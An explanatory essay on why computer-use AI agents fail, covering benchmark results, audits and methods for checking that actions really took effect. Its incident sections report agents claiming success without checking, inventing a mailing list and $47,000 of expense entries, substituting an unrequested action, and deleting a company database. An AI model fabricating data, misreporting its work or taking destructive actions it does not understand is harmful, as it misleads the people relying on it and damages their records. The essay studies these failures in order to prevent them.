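But agents also struggled with tasks that people finish quickly, so something other than length must make those tasks difficult. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7), and 44 percent were hard (below 0.3).

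*OSWorld 2.0* attributes much of the difficulty to hidden state. Here the term covers more than the unsaved edits and keyboard focus that a screenshot doesn't show. It also includes facts the agent must find because the instructions don't mention them, such as the employee details in the old expense report, and facts that change during the task. Agents scored lowest when they had to recover such information, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting sources or respond to updates.

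In one purchase-order task, chat messages changed the rules while the agent was working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval. Neither model had trouble finding the controls it needed. An agent could verify every click in this task and still buy the wrong things because it was following outdated rules.

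The paper also finds that agents often don't check the properties that matter. In the expense task, an agent read the rules for account codes, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Some agents noticed a problem but carried on.

The agents spent 9.8 percent of their activity on verification, almost as much as on carrying out actions (10.1 percent). Recovering from errors and repairing them together took less than 7 percent. Since the agents were already checking, a general instruction to check more might not help much. They needed to check the claim against the rules and then fix what was wrong. However, the figures describe one run per model and don't show how much any change in behavior would have improved the results.

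Much of the work behind the OSWorld 2.0 scores also bypassed the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, and Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these and the graphical interface. An agent that can open a file directly can also check it that way, but one that operates an accounting program over remote desktop often can't do either, so its results could be worse than these scores suggest.

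### The same tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard with agents that worked through commands for each application. Both groups received the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals and starting states, and the same scripts inspected the results.

The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed every check in 59.1 percent of the tasks. The best command-line agent, using the newer GPT-5.5, did so in 48.2 percent. The gap is wider when both kinds of agent use GPT-5.4, since the command-line agent then passed every check in only 24.3 percent.

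This result only seems to contradict the advice to use a programming interface where one exists. An interface helps only if it includes the operation the task needs, and the main problem here was that the commands covered too little of what the applications can do. The original set could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the scripts' checkpoints. After the researchers added missing commands, success rose to 69.3 percent. They used the scoring scripts to find them, so this figure is an upper bound and not a fair result for an ordinary agent.

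Zhou and colleagues then examined 80 failed runs of each kind. The screen agent got the sequence of operations wrong in 61.3 percent of its failures, for example by leaving out a confirmation step or stopping too early. In the other 38.7 percent, it did not find the right menu, tab or setting. They also report that in these failures screen agents often relied on what the interface showed and declared success without checking that the file or saved state existed.

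How often this happened is unclear, because Zhou and colleagues counted each such failure under the navigation or workflow problem that came with it. That is a reasonable way to assign one main cause to each run, but it hides the failure to check, which is the mistake that would matter most in the supplier case. If the agent forgets to confirm the change to the bank details, a check before payment can still prevent the loss.

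Some commands also behaved differently from their documentation, so an agent could follow the instructions exactly and still produce a file that failed the final check. The command-line agents were allowed to inspect files and application data directly, while the screen agents could do so only through the interface. Direct access helps only if the agent uses it and knows what the files and data should contain.

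### Scoring progress along the way

A check of only the final result gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the ninth. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores subgoals. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. People labeled every step of recorded runs, and the researchers used these labels, more than 67,000 of them, to find an AI model that could judge the runs.

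The best agent on OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the feasible subgoals in 77.7 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 74.8 percent. Some models that do well on OSWorld did much worse. MiniMax M3 dropped from 75.2 percent on OSWorld to 28.9 percent, perhaps partly because OSWorld-Pro uses more applications and unfamiliar versions of Linux.

Basic control was mostly reliable for the strongest models. Opus 4.8's clicks advanced a subgoal 92.5 percent of the time, but its drags and other pointer movements did so only 74.3 percent of the time. A step that makes no progress may still be harmless, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again.

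In 94.1 percent of cases, the AI judge agreed with human labels on whether a subgoal was complete, close to the 95.6 percent agreement between people. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals. People marked 15.3 percent of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1 percent. A model that checks an agent's work could have the same weakness and keep sending the agent back to look for a menu option that doesn't exist.

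Unlike the original OSWorld, OSWorld-Pro can mistake an invisibly failed save for a completed one, because its judge works from recorded actions and screenshots. The human labels can't rule out this error, because people labeled the same recordings. OSWorld-Pro also counts a subgoal as complete if the judge finds it complete at any step, so an agent that stored 7042 and later overwrote it would still get credit for the first change. A script that reads the database at the end would detect the error.

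Wang and colleagues also measure how many steps an agent takes per completed subgoal, and treat fewer as better. GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9 and Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9. This measure can reveal wasted steps, such as the 59 that Opus 5 once took without making progress, but it also counts useful checks as extra effort. An agent that reopens the supplier record after saving will look less efficient than one that relies on what the screen shows, if both saves worked.

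### When the benchmark is wrong

A script that inspects the final state can still score a run incorrectly. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures: 57 from OSWorld, 24 from WorkArena, and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench. They took the runs from public collections and spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of application.

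Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46 runs, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

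The benchmarks were wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3 percent. In 16 of these, the script rejected a task the agent had completed. One WebArena agent, for example, had correctly listed five book recommendations. The other seven tasks couldn't be done. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information, and some AssistantBench tasks ran into search engines that didn't work or tests designed to block bots.

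The researchers found no wrong verdicts among the 24 WorkArena failures, but that sample is too small to show that WorkArena avoids errors by reading stored records. If 12 percent of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. OSWorld also reads stored state, and 10 of its 57 verdicts were wrong. Reading stored state doesn't prevent errors when the script accepts only one particular solution and the agent finds another acceptable one.

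Even the overall figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent that accounts only for sample size, not for doubtful labels. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7 percent by Claude to 20.2 percent by one of the human groups. These runs were harder than average to judge because they included every disagreement between the models.

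The sample also contained only recorded failures, so it can't show how often a benchmark passed an agent that had failed. Those false confirmations would worry a company more. Because the 15.3 percent error rate applies only to recorded failures, it can't be added directly to an agent's score. If an agent fails 14 percent of its tasks and 15.3 percent of those verdicts are wrong, the errors affect about two percentage points of its score.

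### What the real failures had in common

Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that decided the outcome in each of the remaining 122 clear failures, which are probably the most useful part of the audit.

| Cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and following the instructions | 43 | 35.2% |
| Clicking, tool use and loss of earlier information | 17 | 13.9% |
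| Unclear which of these applied | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% |

Verification and planning problems far outnumbered errors in carrying out actions. Only nine runs failed because the agent picked the wrong control or position.

However, "Verification and feedback" covers several kinds of mistake. In 36 of the 48 runs, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". In eight runs the agent stopped too early, and only four runs failed mainly because the agent missed a check or got it wrong. The audit is therefore strong evidence that agents overlooked visible signs of failure, but much weaker evidence about changes that looked successful and never reached the database.

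The repeated clicks should also be the easiest of these problems to catch. A simple program could compare consecutive screenshots and stop the agent when the same action keeps producing the same screen. Dong and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it, and they noted that a slow page can look the same as one where the click did nothing.

The exact shares depend on judgment, and the two AI models agreed only moderately about causes, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The large difference between verification problems and misplaced clicks is more believable than the small one between verification and planning problems. The web runs came from a collection published in 2025, and newer agents may fail differently.

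### Agents that check again after their last change

If poor checking causes failures, runs with more checking should succeed more often. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied checking in software development, using a benchmark of 105 tasks involving websites, games, mobile apps and the operation of online services. The agent can edit the code and use the running program on screen.

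In one task, the agent must repair a game in which the counter jumps from 0/2 to 2/2 when the player picks up a single item. It has to reproduce the fault, fix the code and make sure the rest of the game still works. Independent tests then run the repaired program. These tests must reject the original faulty version and accept a known correct repair. The researchers also try them on plausible but incomplete repairs.

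Wang and colleagues use records of the runs to examine which behaviors are correlated with successful repairs. One would expect agents that use the program again after their last edit to succeed more often, but even a large difference wouldn't prove that rechecking caused the success.

An agent that checks its work and finds a fault will usually edit the code again, so that check no longer counts as one made after the last edit. The runs that end with a check are therefore largely those in which the agent saw nothing wrong, and many of those repairs may have been correct before the final check. Other runs may end without a check because the agent ran out of allowed actions while still struggling with the code, or because the program no longer started. Easier tasks and stronger models could also lead to both more checking and more success.

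A fairer test would assign the check at random. Researchers could let agents work until they were ready to submit, then require half of them to use the program again and let them make corrections. Any difference in success would come from the extra check and the repairs that followed. Checking probably helps, since an agent can't repair a fault it never notices. But comparing runs with and without a final check would probably overstate the benefit.

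### Whether computer use is solved

Computer use can fairly be called largely solved for tasks that take a few minutes in common programs, when the instruction is clear and nothing unexpected happens. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several companies report scores above the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch materials called the model "the world's best computer use model".

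The opposite reading rests on tasks that take an hour or more, where the agent has to find unstated information and get every detail right. *OSWorld 2.0* concluded in June that agents were far from reliable at such work. The share of tasks fully completed has risen a lot since then, but it is still below half in the best results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Hong didn't test screen control, so the result is mainly evidence about finishing professional work.

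The supplier task has features of both. Changing an account number and paying an invoice takes a few minutes, and a current agent could probably fill in the form. But the agent would also have to find any pending approval or earlier payment in an unfamiliar program. A benchmark score of 90 percent gives no assurance that it would, and no script will check the database before the money goes out unless the company provides one.

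## Where working agent software loses track of effects

Ordinary software components called tools connect an agent's model to the screen. If a tool returns "success" for a save that failed, a better model may not help, because it would still have little evidence of the failure.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines these tools in 40 open-source agents and reports 335 confirmed failures. It counts a failure when the tools let the agent's view of the task diverge from the program's actual state. The consequences range from crashes and endless loops to wrong results that look like success.

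### How 99 failures became 335

The researchers started with about 500 projects on GitHub, where developers publish code and users report faults in it. They kept 40 working agents: 16 for the web, 17 for desktop computers and seven for phones. Most were less than a year old.

These projects had about 2,000 fault reports. Keyword filters and an AI classifier removed most of them, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand, which left 208 candidates. Developers had already closed half of these, so the researchers could read their discussions and fixes. They wrote 62 tasks, such as booking a flight, from the open reports and ran each one 20 times with a three-minute limit. They confirmed 99 of the candidates.

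They then searched for each of the 99 mistakes in the other 39 applications, and counted another case whenever they found the same mistake and could reproduce the failure. This added 236 cases, so about 70 percent of the collection comes from the search rather than from reports.

The search is good evidence that different developers make the same mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent fails in use. A mistake that ruins every run counts the same as one that ruins one run in a thousand, and the search could only find more examples of mistakes already among the 99. The percentages are therefore shares of the faults collected. If 31 percent of those faults fall under planning, planning may still cause a different share of failed runs.

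The kinds of failures researchers find can also depend heavily on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared cases from GitHub with cases from published research. The share of failures that occurred in carrying out actions was 48 percentage points higher in the GitHub cases (95 percent confidence interval, 41 to 56). The paper leaves open whether such failures are more common in the software on GitHub or whether developers just notice and report them more.

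This is also a reason not to compare the 335 failures, which are software faults, directly with the failed runs in Dong and colleagues' benchmark audit.

### Four phases of the loop

Shao and colleagues divide the agent's cycle into four phases and assign each failure to the earliest phase in which something went wrong.

| Phase | What the software does | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Captures the screen or list of controls, and locates the target | 88 | 26.3% |
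| Planning | Prepares the model's input, and decides whether to continue, retry or stop | 104 | 31.0% |
| Execution | Turns the model's request into a click, keystroke or command | 82 | 24.5% |
| Feedback | Returns the result, and keeps track of windows and sessions | 61 | 18.2% |

Because each case is counted only under the earliest phase that went wrong, the feedback share probably understates how often agents received a wrong result. For example, if a hidden window intercepts a click and the tool then returns "success", the case is counted under observation, not feedback.

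The researchers distinguish 11 patterns within the phases. The counts for these patterns are less dependable than the phase totals, which do add up. The paper attributes 63.0 percent of all failures to four of the patterns, but its figures for the individual patterns allow at most about 58.5 percent.

Some failure patterns have little to do with effects and tend to be easy to notice. One browser agent could send more than 530,000 tokens of web page to a model with a limit of 128,000. Another program crashed because the model left out the comma between two coordinates.

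### The patterns that concern effects

The most common pattern is a missing progress check, which affected 26 of the 40 applications (65 percent). The software should compare the results of successive steps and do something different when nothing has changed. Without this check, the agent can repeat a useless action until it runs out of steps.

In one case, an agent called computer_use_ootb had to choose an option from a dropdown list. It opened the list and took a screenshot, but taking the screenshot closed the list, so the agent repeated these two steps indefinitely. A developer who adds a screenshot after every step might not expect the check to undo the action. Another agent, Windows-Use, kept typing into a field that had stopped responding.

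Dong and colleagues also found in their audit that useless repetition was the main verification problem. The matching results make it fairly likely that this problem is common in practice, though neither study measured how often it occurs in business use.

In 13 applications (33 percent), the software accepted a claimed result or a target without checking that it existed. The browser agent gemini-browser reported saving a file it hadn't written, and no error appeared. Another agent reported a change to an interface that hadn't changed. The phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements, but this raised an error that someone could notice.

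Missing preconditions also affected 13 applications. An agent called Surf typed terminal commands before it had opened a terminal, and AppAgent typed a message before it had activated the chat field. (The remedies are mostly a matter of timing and of checking the target first.)

The software can also change the meaning of a model's request before executing it, as happened in ten applications (25 percent). For example, autoMate replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with one of 500. The model then has a wrong record of its actions and may look for the effect in the wrong part of the page. Clevrr-Computer dropped spaces when it typed quickly, a related fault that the researchers classify under timing. An agent that relies on its memory of the request and doesn't check the result can't discover either error.

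Lost sessions and similar failures affected 23 applications (58 percent). While Surf was booking a flight, its virtual machine shut down. Surf tried to extend the machine's running time only afterwards and received an error saying that the machine didn't exist. In related cases, agents treated a black screen as an ordinary display problem and kept refreshing and clicking. If the session with the accounting program ended just after the agent clicked Save, the agent would need to find out whether the new account number had reached the database, which it couldn't do by clicking in the dead window.

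The agent program desktop-agent ended its own run by pressing Escape to close a failed dialog. Another part of the software was listening for Escape as the user's signal to stop, and it treated the agent's keypress as the user's.

Of the 335 failures, 119 (about 36 percent) produced wrong behavior and gave no stop signal. This is a better measure of silent failures than the 86.6 percent (about 290 cases) that Shao and colleagues cite as evidence that failures are often silent. Their figure covers all failures with wrong results, including many in which the software also crashed or stopped. The share of silent failures may be higher for agents in general, since the collection began with reports from people who had noticed a problem.

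### A message that never left

ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop operates a computer through screenshots. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a user told it to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimized its main window to see the desktop but kept a small transparent status window on top.

The agent typed the greeting into WhatsApp, which worked because nothing covered the text field. It then located the Send button in the screenshot and clicked at its coordinates. The agent's own status window was in front of the button, so the operating system delivered the click to that window instead of WhatsApp, and the greeting was not sent.

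The model had located the right button but had no information about which window would receive a click there, and the transparent window gave no clear visual clue. The successful typing made the failure harder to suspect because it was evidence that the agent was working in the right program. A check that the agent had entered the right text would have passed, but the greeting was presumably still in the text field after the click, so another look at the screen could have revealed the problem.

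### Success before the screen changes

Another example is cua, a set of open-source tools for building computer-use agents. When the model requests a key press, the tool sends it to the operating system and returns "success" to the model once the operating system acknowledges it. The screen may not have finished redrawing by then, so the next screenshot can still show the state before the key press.

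The model now has a success message and a screenshot that shows no change. If it relies on the screenshot, it may press the key again, which on a payment form could pay the invoice twice. If it relies on the message, it will continue, which is correct this time, but the tool would have returned the same message if the program had ignored the key.

Shao and colleagues found about 11 cases of this kind of timing problem, in eight applications (20 percent). Their method may have missed some because it excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs due to an unstable environment, and timing problems often come and go with the speed of the machine or network. Waiting was the largest cause of failure in the research on flaky interface tests, which is a reason to expect more timing problems than they found.

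### "Completed" without a look at the page

Shao and colleagues found that one of the browser agent Skyvern's helper functions reported actions as completed without observing the page again or testing whether anything had changed. The function passed an instruction to page.act, a command that uses AI to perform an action on a web page, and reported the action as completed as soon as the command returned.

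Skyvern's documentation lists page.act as returning no value, so when the command ends normally, the calling program receives no information except that no error occurred. If the version the researchers examined worked the same way, "completed" could mean only that the command ended without an error.

The documentation also lists a separate command, page.validate. The developer states a condition, an AI model compares it with the current page, and the command returns true or false. A developer can add the missing check in one line, but has to remember to add it and choose the condition. "The form shows 7042" would be a poor condition, because it is true before anyone saves the form.

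### A checker that reads the code

The missing check in Skyvern is visible in its source code, so a program can look for such gaps before anyone runs the agent. Shao and colleagues built MalvaGuard, a static checker that analyzes the code without executing it.

MalvaGuard first finds the places where an agent calls a model, reads the screen, performs an action or updates its state. Each of its rules pairs one of these operations with a guard that should accompany it, such as a limit on repeated attempts or a test of the result. MalvaGuard searches for the guard in the surrounding function and in helper functions in the same file, and issues a warning if it finds none. It then groups related warnings into defects and suggests what kind of check to add for each.

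The researchers tested it on 20 further applications, in which they had identified 112 real defects. MalvaGuard flagged 497 locations and grouped them into 150 suspected defects. Of these, 86 matched the researchers' list and 64 didn't:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{86}{150}=57.3\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{86}{112}=76.8\%$$

A developer would have to look through 150 reports to find 86 real problems, which seems acceptable for a check before release. However, the list of 112 defects includes only those the researchers found in fault reports, code changes and test runs, so the recall doesn't account for any they missed. Some of the 64 unmatched reports could also point to real problems.

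MalvaGuard found every known defect in four patterns, including lost sessions. It did worse on missing progress checks, missing preconditions and wrongly located targets. The first two matter most for tracking effects, and they are harder to find because the relevant code is often spread over several files. MalvaGuard also can't detect conditions that arise only while the agent is running, such as an unexpected human-verification check on a website.

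It also raises false alarms when a guard is elsewhere. In Skyvern, it flagged a 0.3-second pause after the agent pressed Escape to close a possible overlay. The researchers rejected this warning because the pause was part of a recovery procedure. If the next attempt failed, the software would return control to the model to plan again.

More fundamentally, finding a guard in the code doesn't establish that the guard tests the right thing. MalvaGuard recommended that the Skyvern helper check the visible state of the interface, but that check can pass even if nothing has reached the database. Shao and colleagues also evaluated only how well MalvaGuard detects defects, so the results don't show how many failures its suggested repairs would prevent.

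This section describes open-source agents as they were on January 1, 2026. Commercial products may check more carefully, but outsiders usually can't inspect their code.

### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

Incident reports can show what happens when an agent continues for many steps after an action fails. One of the best known concerns Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands, so it can receive error messages directly without having to find them on a screen.

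In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was trying out the tool. According to a report quoted by Slashdot, Gupta asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Vanlightly read the transcript and describes the sequence in *Remediation*. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and issued commands to move the files into the missing folder. It then listed the contents of the original folder, found no files and declared this stage complete.

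The agent checked its work in the original folder, which would be empty whether the move had succeeded or the files had been lost on the way. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened.

Accounts differ on what happened to the files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* reports the allegation that the move commands overwrote all but one of them. This can happen if a command treats the missing folder's name as a new file name, because each file then replaces the one before it. A commenter under *Another AI fail*, a forum post about the incident, objects that moving a file to a missing folder produces an error and deletes nothing. Either account can be right, depending on the exact command and its options.

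Gupta's explanation doesn't settle the question. A comment in the Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, quotes Gupta as claiming "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command-line tool and saying that AI helped write the technical analysis. Gemini's apology isn't good evidence either, because its statement that the folder command had "likely" failed was a guess made afterwards by the same model that had misread the results.

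Failures typically seem to surface late in agents that work through commands. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzed 1,794 runs of coding agents across seven leading models and 89 tasks. Most failures came from mistaken assumptions or missing information. They typically began early and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

### Empty files, empty changes and invented receipts

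A false belief can also spread from one agent to others. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the operator's own account of a 2025 experiment, describes four agents organizing a public event in San Francisco. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name described it as an export of the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people told them the list had never existed. A check that the file existed would have passed, so finding the problem required opening the file.

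Beni's *My AI Agent Spent $5.84 and Did Nothing* describes a similar failure. A coding agent worked for almost 15 minutes and reported that it had completed its task, but the change it proposed on GitHub contained no changed files. Beni had already fixed six faults in which the agent ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, without having done any work. Those fixes did not catch the new failure.

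DZone's *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses* describes the most relevant case from business software, though it is also the hardest to verify. When an agent processing receipts for an unnamed company couldn't read a faded or handwritten receipt, it filled in plausible details and continued. It created 340 false entries in three weeks. An accountant discovered them during a routine reconciliation, partly because the address of one supposed restaurant belonged to a parking garage.

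If the account is accurate, the expense program stored exactly what the agent entered, and the error occurred in reading the receipt. Comparing the database with the agent's input would therefore have found nothing wrong. The false entries could have been exposed only by comparing them with the receipts or another outside source.

An agent may also replace an action it can't perform with a different one. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent was supposed to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client instead, without properly verifying that the information was gone. The agent may well have succeeded in disabling the client, but that makes the emails harder to reach without deleting them.

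Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent reportedly admitted afterwards that it had guessed and had not understood the command before running it. Crane, who made the incident public, wrote that the deletion had also erased the backups, while the hosting company, Railway, says that it restored the data. A check after the command would only have confirmed that the deletion had worked, so the agent needed to establish beforehand what the command would delete.

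## Naming the expected effect and timing the action

An agent can catch many of these failures if it decides before acting what the action should change and how to check for that change. The procedure has four steps: write the postcondition, record the starting value, check the preconditions, and wait for the right signal before reading the result.

### Writing the postcondition

Preconditions and postconditions come from the theory of programs (*StateMirror*, 2026). Programmers can sometimes prove from the code that a postcondition will hold. An agent working in an old accounting program can't see the code, so it has to test the postcondition after each action that matters.

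A useful postcondition would be false if the action had failed. Here are three that an agent might write before it saves the supplier's new account number.

| Postcondition | How it could be true while the database still holds 3318 |
|---|---|
| The page changed | A cursor blinked, or an error message appeared |
| A saved message appears | The program showed the message before the server answered, or the message is left over from an earlier save |
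| The reopened supplier record shows 7042 | The program displayed a copy from memory |

The third is by far the strongest, but an agent with access to files can do better. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker reads the saved result, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet file, and rejects evidence that exists only in a file the agent created. For example, a "paid 4,200" entry found only in the agent's own log would be rejected.

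The agent should write the postcondition before it acts. If it waits, it may choose a condition that the screen already meets, such as showing the number it has just typed. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, hide the purpose of each step from the model that describes its result, because a model that knows the agent meant to save a file may report that it was saved. For the same reason, "Which account number does the record show?" is a better question than "Does the record show 7042?"

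The answer also needs a third option besides true and false. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds "unknown" for changes that may not be visible yet, and requires the check to be read-only so that the agent can safely repeat it. With only two options, a slow save would look like a failed one. (Reopening a record is nearly read-only, though some old programs lock a record for other users while it is open.)

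Checking a strong postcondition takes extra steps, and an agent doesn't need to do it after opening a menu. Suh and colleagues argue that a check before each action catches most of what a check after the previous action would find, because each action assumes the last one worked. This is true only if someone has written the assumption down. Clicking Pay requires an open invoice and an active Pay button, and both can be present while the database still holds account number 3318. "The stored account number is 7042" therefore has to be an explicit precondition of Pay. The payment needs its own check afterward because no later action follows whose precondition check would catch a failure.

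Confirmation can also come from outside the agent. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) suggests an automatic message from the other system or a user's approval, either of which must arrive before the agent relies on the change in its next step.

### Recording the starting value

Before editing, the agent should open the supplier record and note the account number, 3318. If the reopened record shows 7042, the number has changed. Without the first reading, the agent couldn't rule out that 7042 had been there all along.

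The supplier's record can easily show the new number before the agent changes anything. A colleague may have made the change earlier, or the agent may have opened a second entry for the supplier that someone had already updated. In either case, the check after Save would pass even if Save did nothing. If the record shows neither the old number nor the new one at the start, the agent should stop and ask, because it has the wrong supplier or outdated instructions.

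Old results are a particular problem in daily tasks because yesterday's output often looks like today's. Suh and colleagues included such cases when they trained reusable procedures, for example by starting some runs with outdated values already in the output file.

For a payment, the starting value is a count. If the program lists $n_0$ payments for the invoice beforehand, it should list

$$n_1 = n_0 + 1$$

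afterwards, and $n_0$ should be zero. The weaker statement "a payment of 4,200 dollars exists" would also be true if a colleague had paid that morning. The count can still mislead if the colleague pays at the same moment, so the agent should also note the time and payment number of any new entry.

The agent should take both readings from a freshly opened record. A first reading taken after typing would give 7042. It also helps to record a few values that should stay the same, such as the supplier's telephone number, because an account number typed into the wrong field may overwrite one of them.

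### Checking the preconditions

Just before typing or clicking, the agent has to confirm that the input will go where it intends. For the supplier's account number, this means that:

- the accounting program is the active window;
- the open record belongs to the right supplier;
- the account field has the keyboard focus;
- no dialog covers the form.

Before clicking Save, the agent also has to check that the button is enabled.

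When the program provides an accessibility tree, ordinary code can read most of this exactly. *UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system for Windows that plans several actions in one call to the model and validates the sequence with quick checks on the state of the controls. These checks can't replace the second item on the list, because Save looks the same on every supplier's record. The agent also has to read the supplier's name or number.

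Sometimes the agent can't establish a precondition, for example because the supplier number is too blurred to read on a remote desktop. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends refusing an action that a program can't verify in advance. The agent knows when it has refused an action and can try again. The paper deals with typed commands and file edits, which code can inspect more easily than a screen. An agent that applied the rule to every click would be unable to continue, but the rule seems right for clicking Pay.

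### How well models judge preconditions

Over remote desktop, a model has to judge an action's preconditions from a picture, and early models did this badly. In 2024, Wornow and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 30 web workflows. They wrote down the preconditions for each action, such as a button being visible and enabled. They showed the model either the screen just before the action, where the precondition held, or a random earlier screen, and asked whether the action was possible.

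GPT-4's precision was 0.67 and its recall 0.36, so a third of its "yes" answers were wrong, and it recognized only about a third of the screens on which the agent could have gone ahead. Wornow and colleagues suggest that relying on screenshots was part of the problem, since a screenshot may not show the blinking cursor that marks where typed text will go. Some answers counted as wrong may have been right, because a button can be visible on an earlier screen too.

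This result is now mainly of historical interest. Suh and colleagues tested two newer open models at deciding whether to allow each action in procedures that had worked before. The model sees the task, the next action, a short explanation of the action's purpose and the current screen, and answers yes or no. The software blocks the action if the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.78. To create cases where an action should be blocked, they started correct procedures from altered states, for example with a document closed or a dialog open.

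| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions wrongly allowed, out of 24 | 17 | 6 |
| Correct runs wrongly interrupted | at most 8.4% | 9.4–25.0% |
| Median time per check | 1.5 s | 1.6 s |

The second model is much better at stopping bad actions, but it interrupts more good runs. With only 24 cases, its true rate of wrongly allowed actions could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 45 percent. The test was probably also a little easy, because the researchers added rules about dialogs and inactive windows after an earlier version missed such cases.

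These models are fairly small, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. The threshold is also a choice. Suh and colleagues assume that a needless interruption is worse than a missed error, as long as separate safeguards cover irreversible actions. For a payment, a missed error is worse, so a company should set a lower threshold for clicking Pay than for opening a menu.

### The screen can change while the model thinks

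A correct check can be out of date by the time the agent clicks. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the gap between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, which is long enough for a dialog to open.

On an ordinary desktop, changes during the gap rarely affect the target. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran an agent on 100 OSWorld tasks. The screen changed noticeably during the gap in 17.4 percent of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2 percent of the actions that had a target. On web pages designed to keep changing, the area around the target changed in 15.9 percent of such actions when the researchers switched off their check before each action.

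Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the model was thinking. Seven agents failed when the layout moved, typically by clicking on whatever now occupied the spot. The other three acted on page elements instead of coordinates, so their clicks either landed on the intended element or failed. But all ten went wrong when the button stayed in place and its meaning changed. In one task, the agent was allowed to spend up to 600 dollars on a ticket, and the price rose from 500 to 700 while the model was thinking. Warning the agent about page updates in its instructions made no measurable difference, presumably because the model still had only the old page to reason about.

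A quick check by ordinary code just before the click helps. Jiang and colleagues recorded changes to the page's structure and layout while the agent planned, and canceled the action if there were any. This shortened the unprotected period from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds, and no wrong action got through in ten runs of each of 14 cases. However, the test counted only wrong actions, so a program that canceled everything would have scored just as well. Real pages constantly change for harmless reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that their check can cause unnecessary pauses.

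Xu developed a similar check for desktops. The software takes a new screenshot and compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target with the same square in the old screenshot. It also compares the rest of the screen and looks for new warning windows. Xu reports that the check takes less than 0.1 seconds and caused no false alarms in 30 trials, though with so few trials the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 10 percent.

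Su and colleagues tested Xu's check independently and got less convincing results. The check took 1.4 seconds per click and canceled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. On OSWorld, the agent's success hardly changed (67.3 percent with the check and 66.3 percent without). On the changing web pages, success fell from 39.5 to 33.3 percent, mostly because the check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that mattered. Su and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and success varied by about four points between runs, so the drop is uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, so it may be better to compare only the target and the few fields that matter, such as the supplier's name and the amount.

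Comparing two screenshots can't reveal a problem that looks the same in both. Xu's check missed nearly every case in which an invisible page element intercepted the click. It would probably also have missed the transparent status window over WhatsApp's Send button, because that window was already there when the agent took its screenshot. An out-of-date invoice list causes the same problem. If the program loaded the list at 10:00 and a colleague paid an invoice at 10:02, two screenshots taken at 10:05 will both show the invoice as unpaid. The agent should therefore reload the invoice shortly before paying it.

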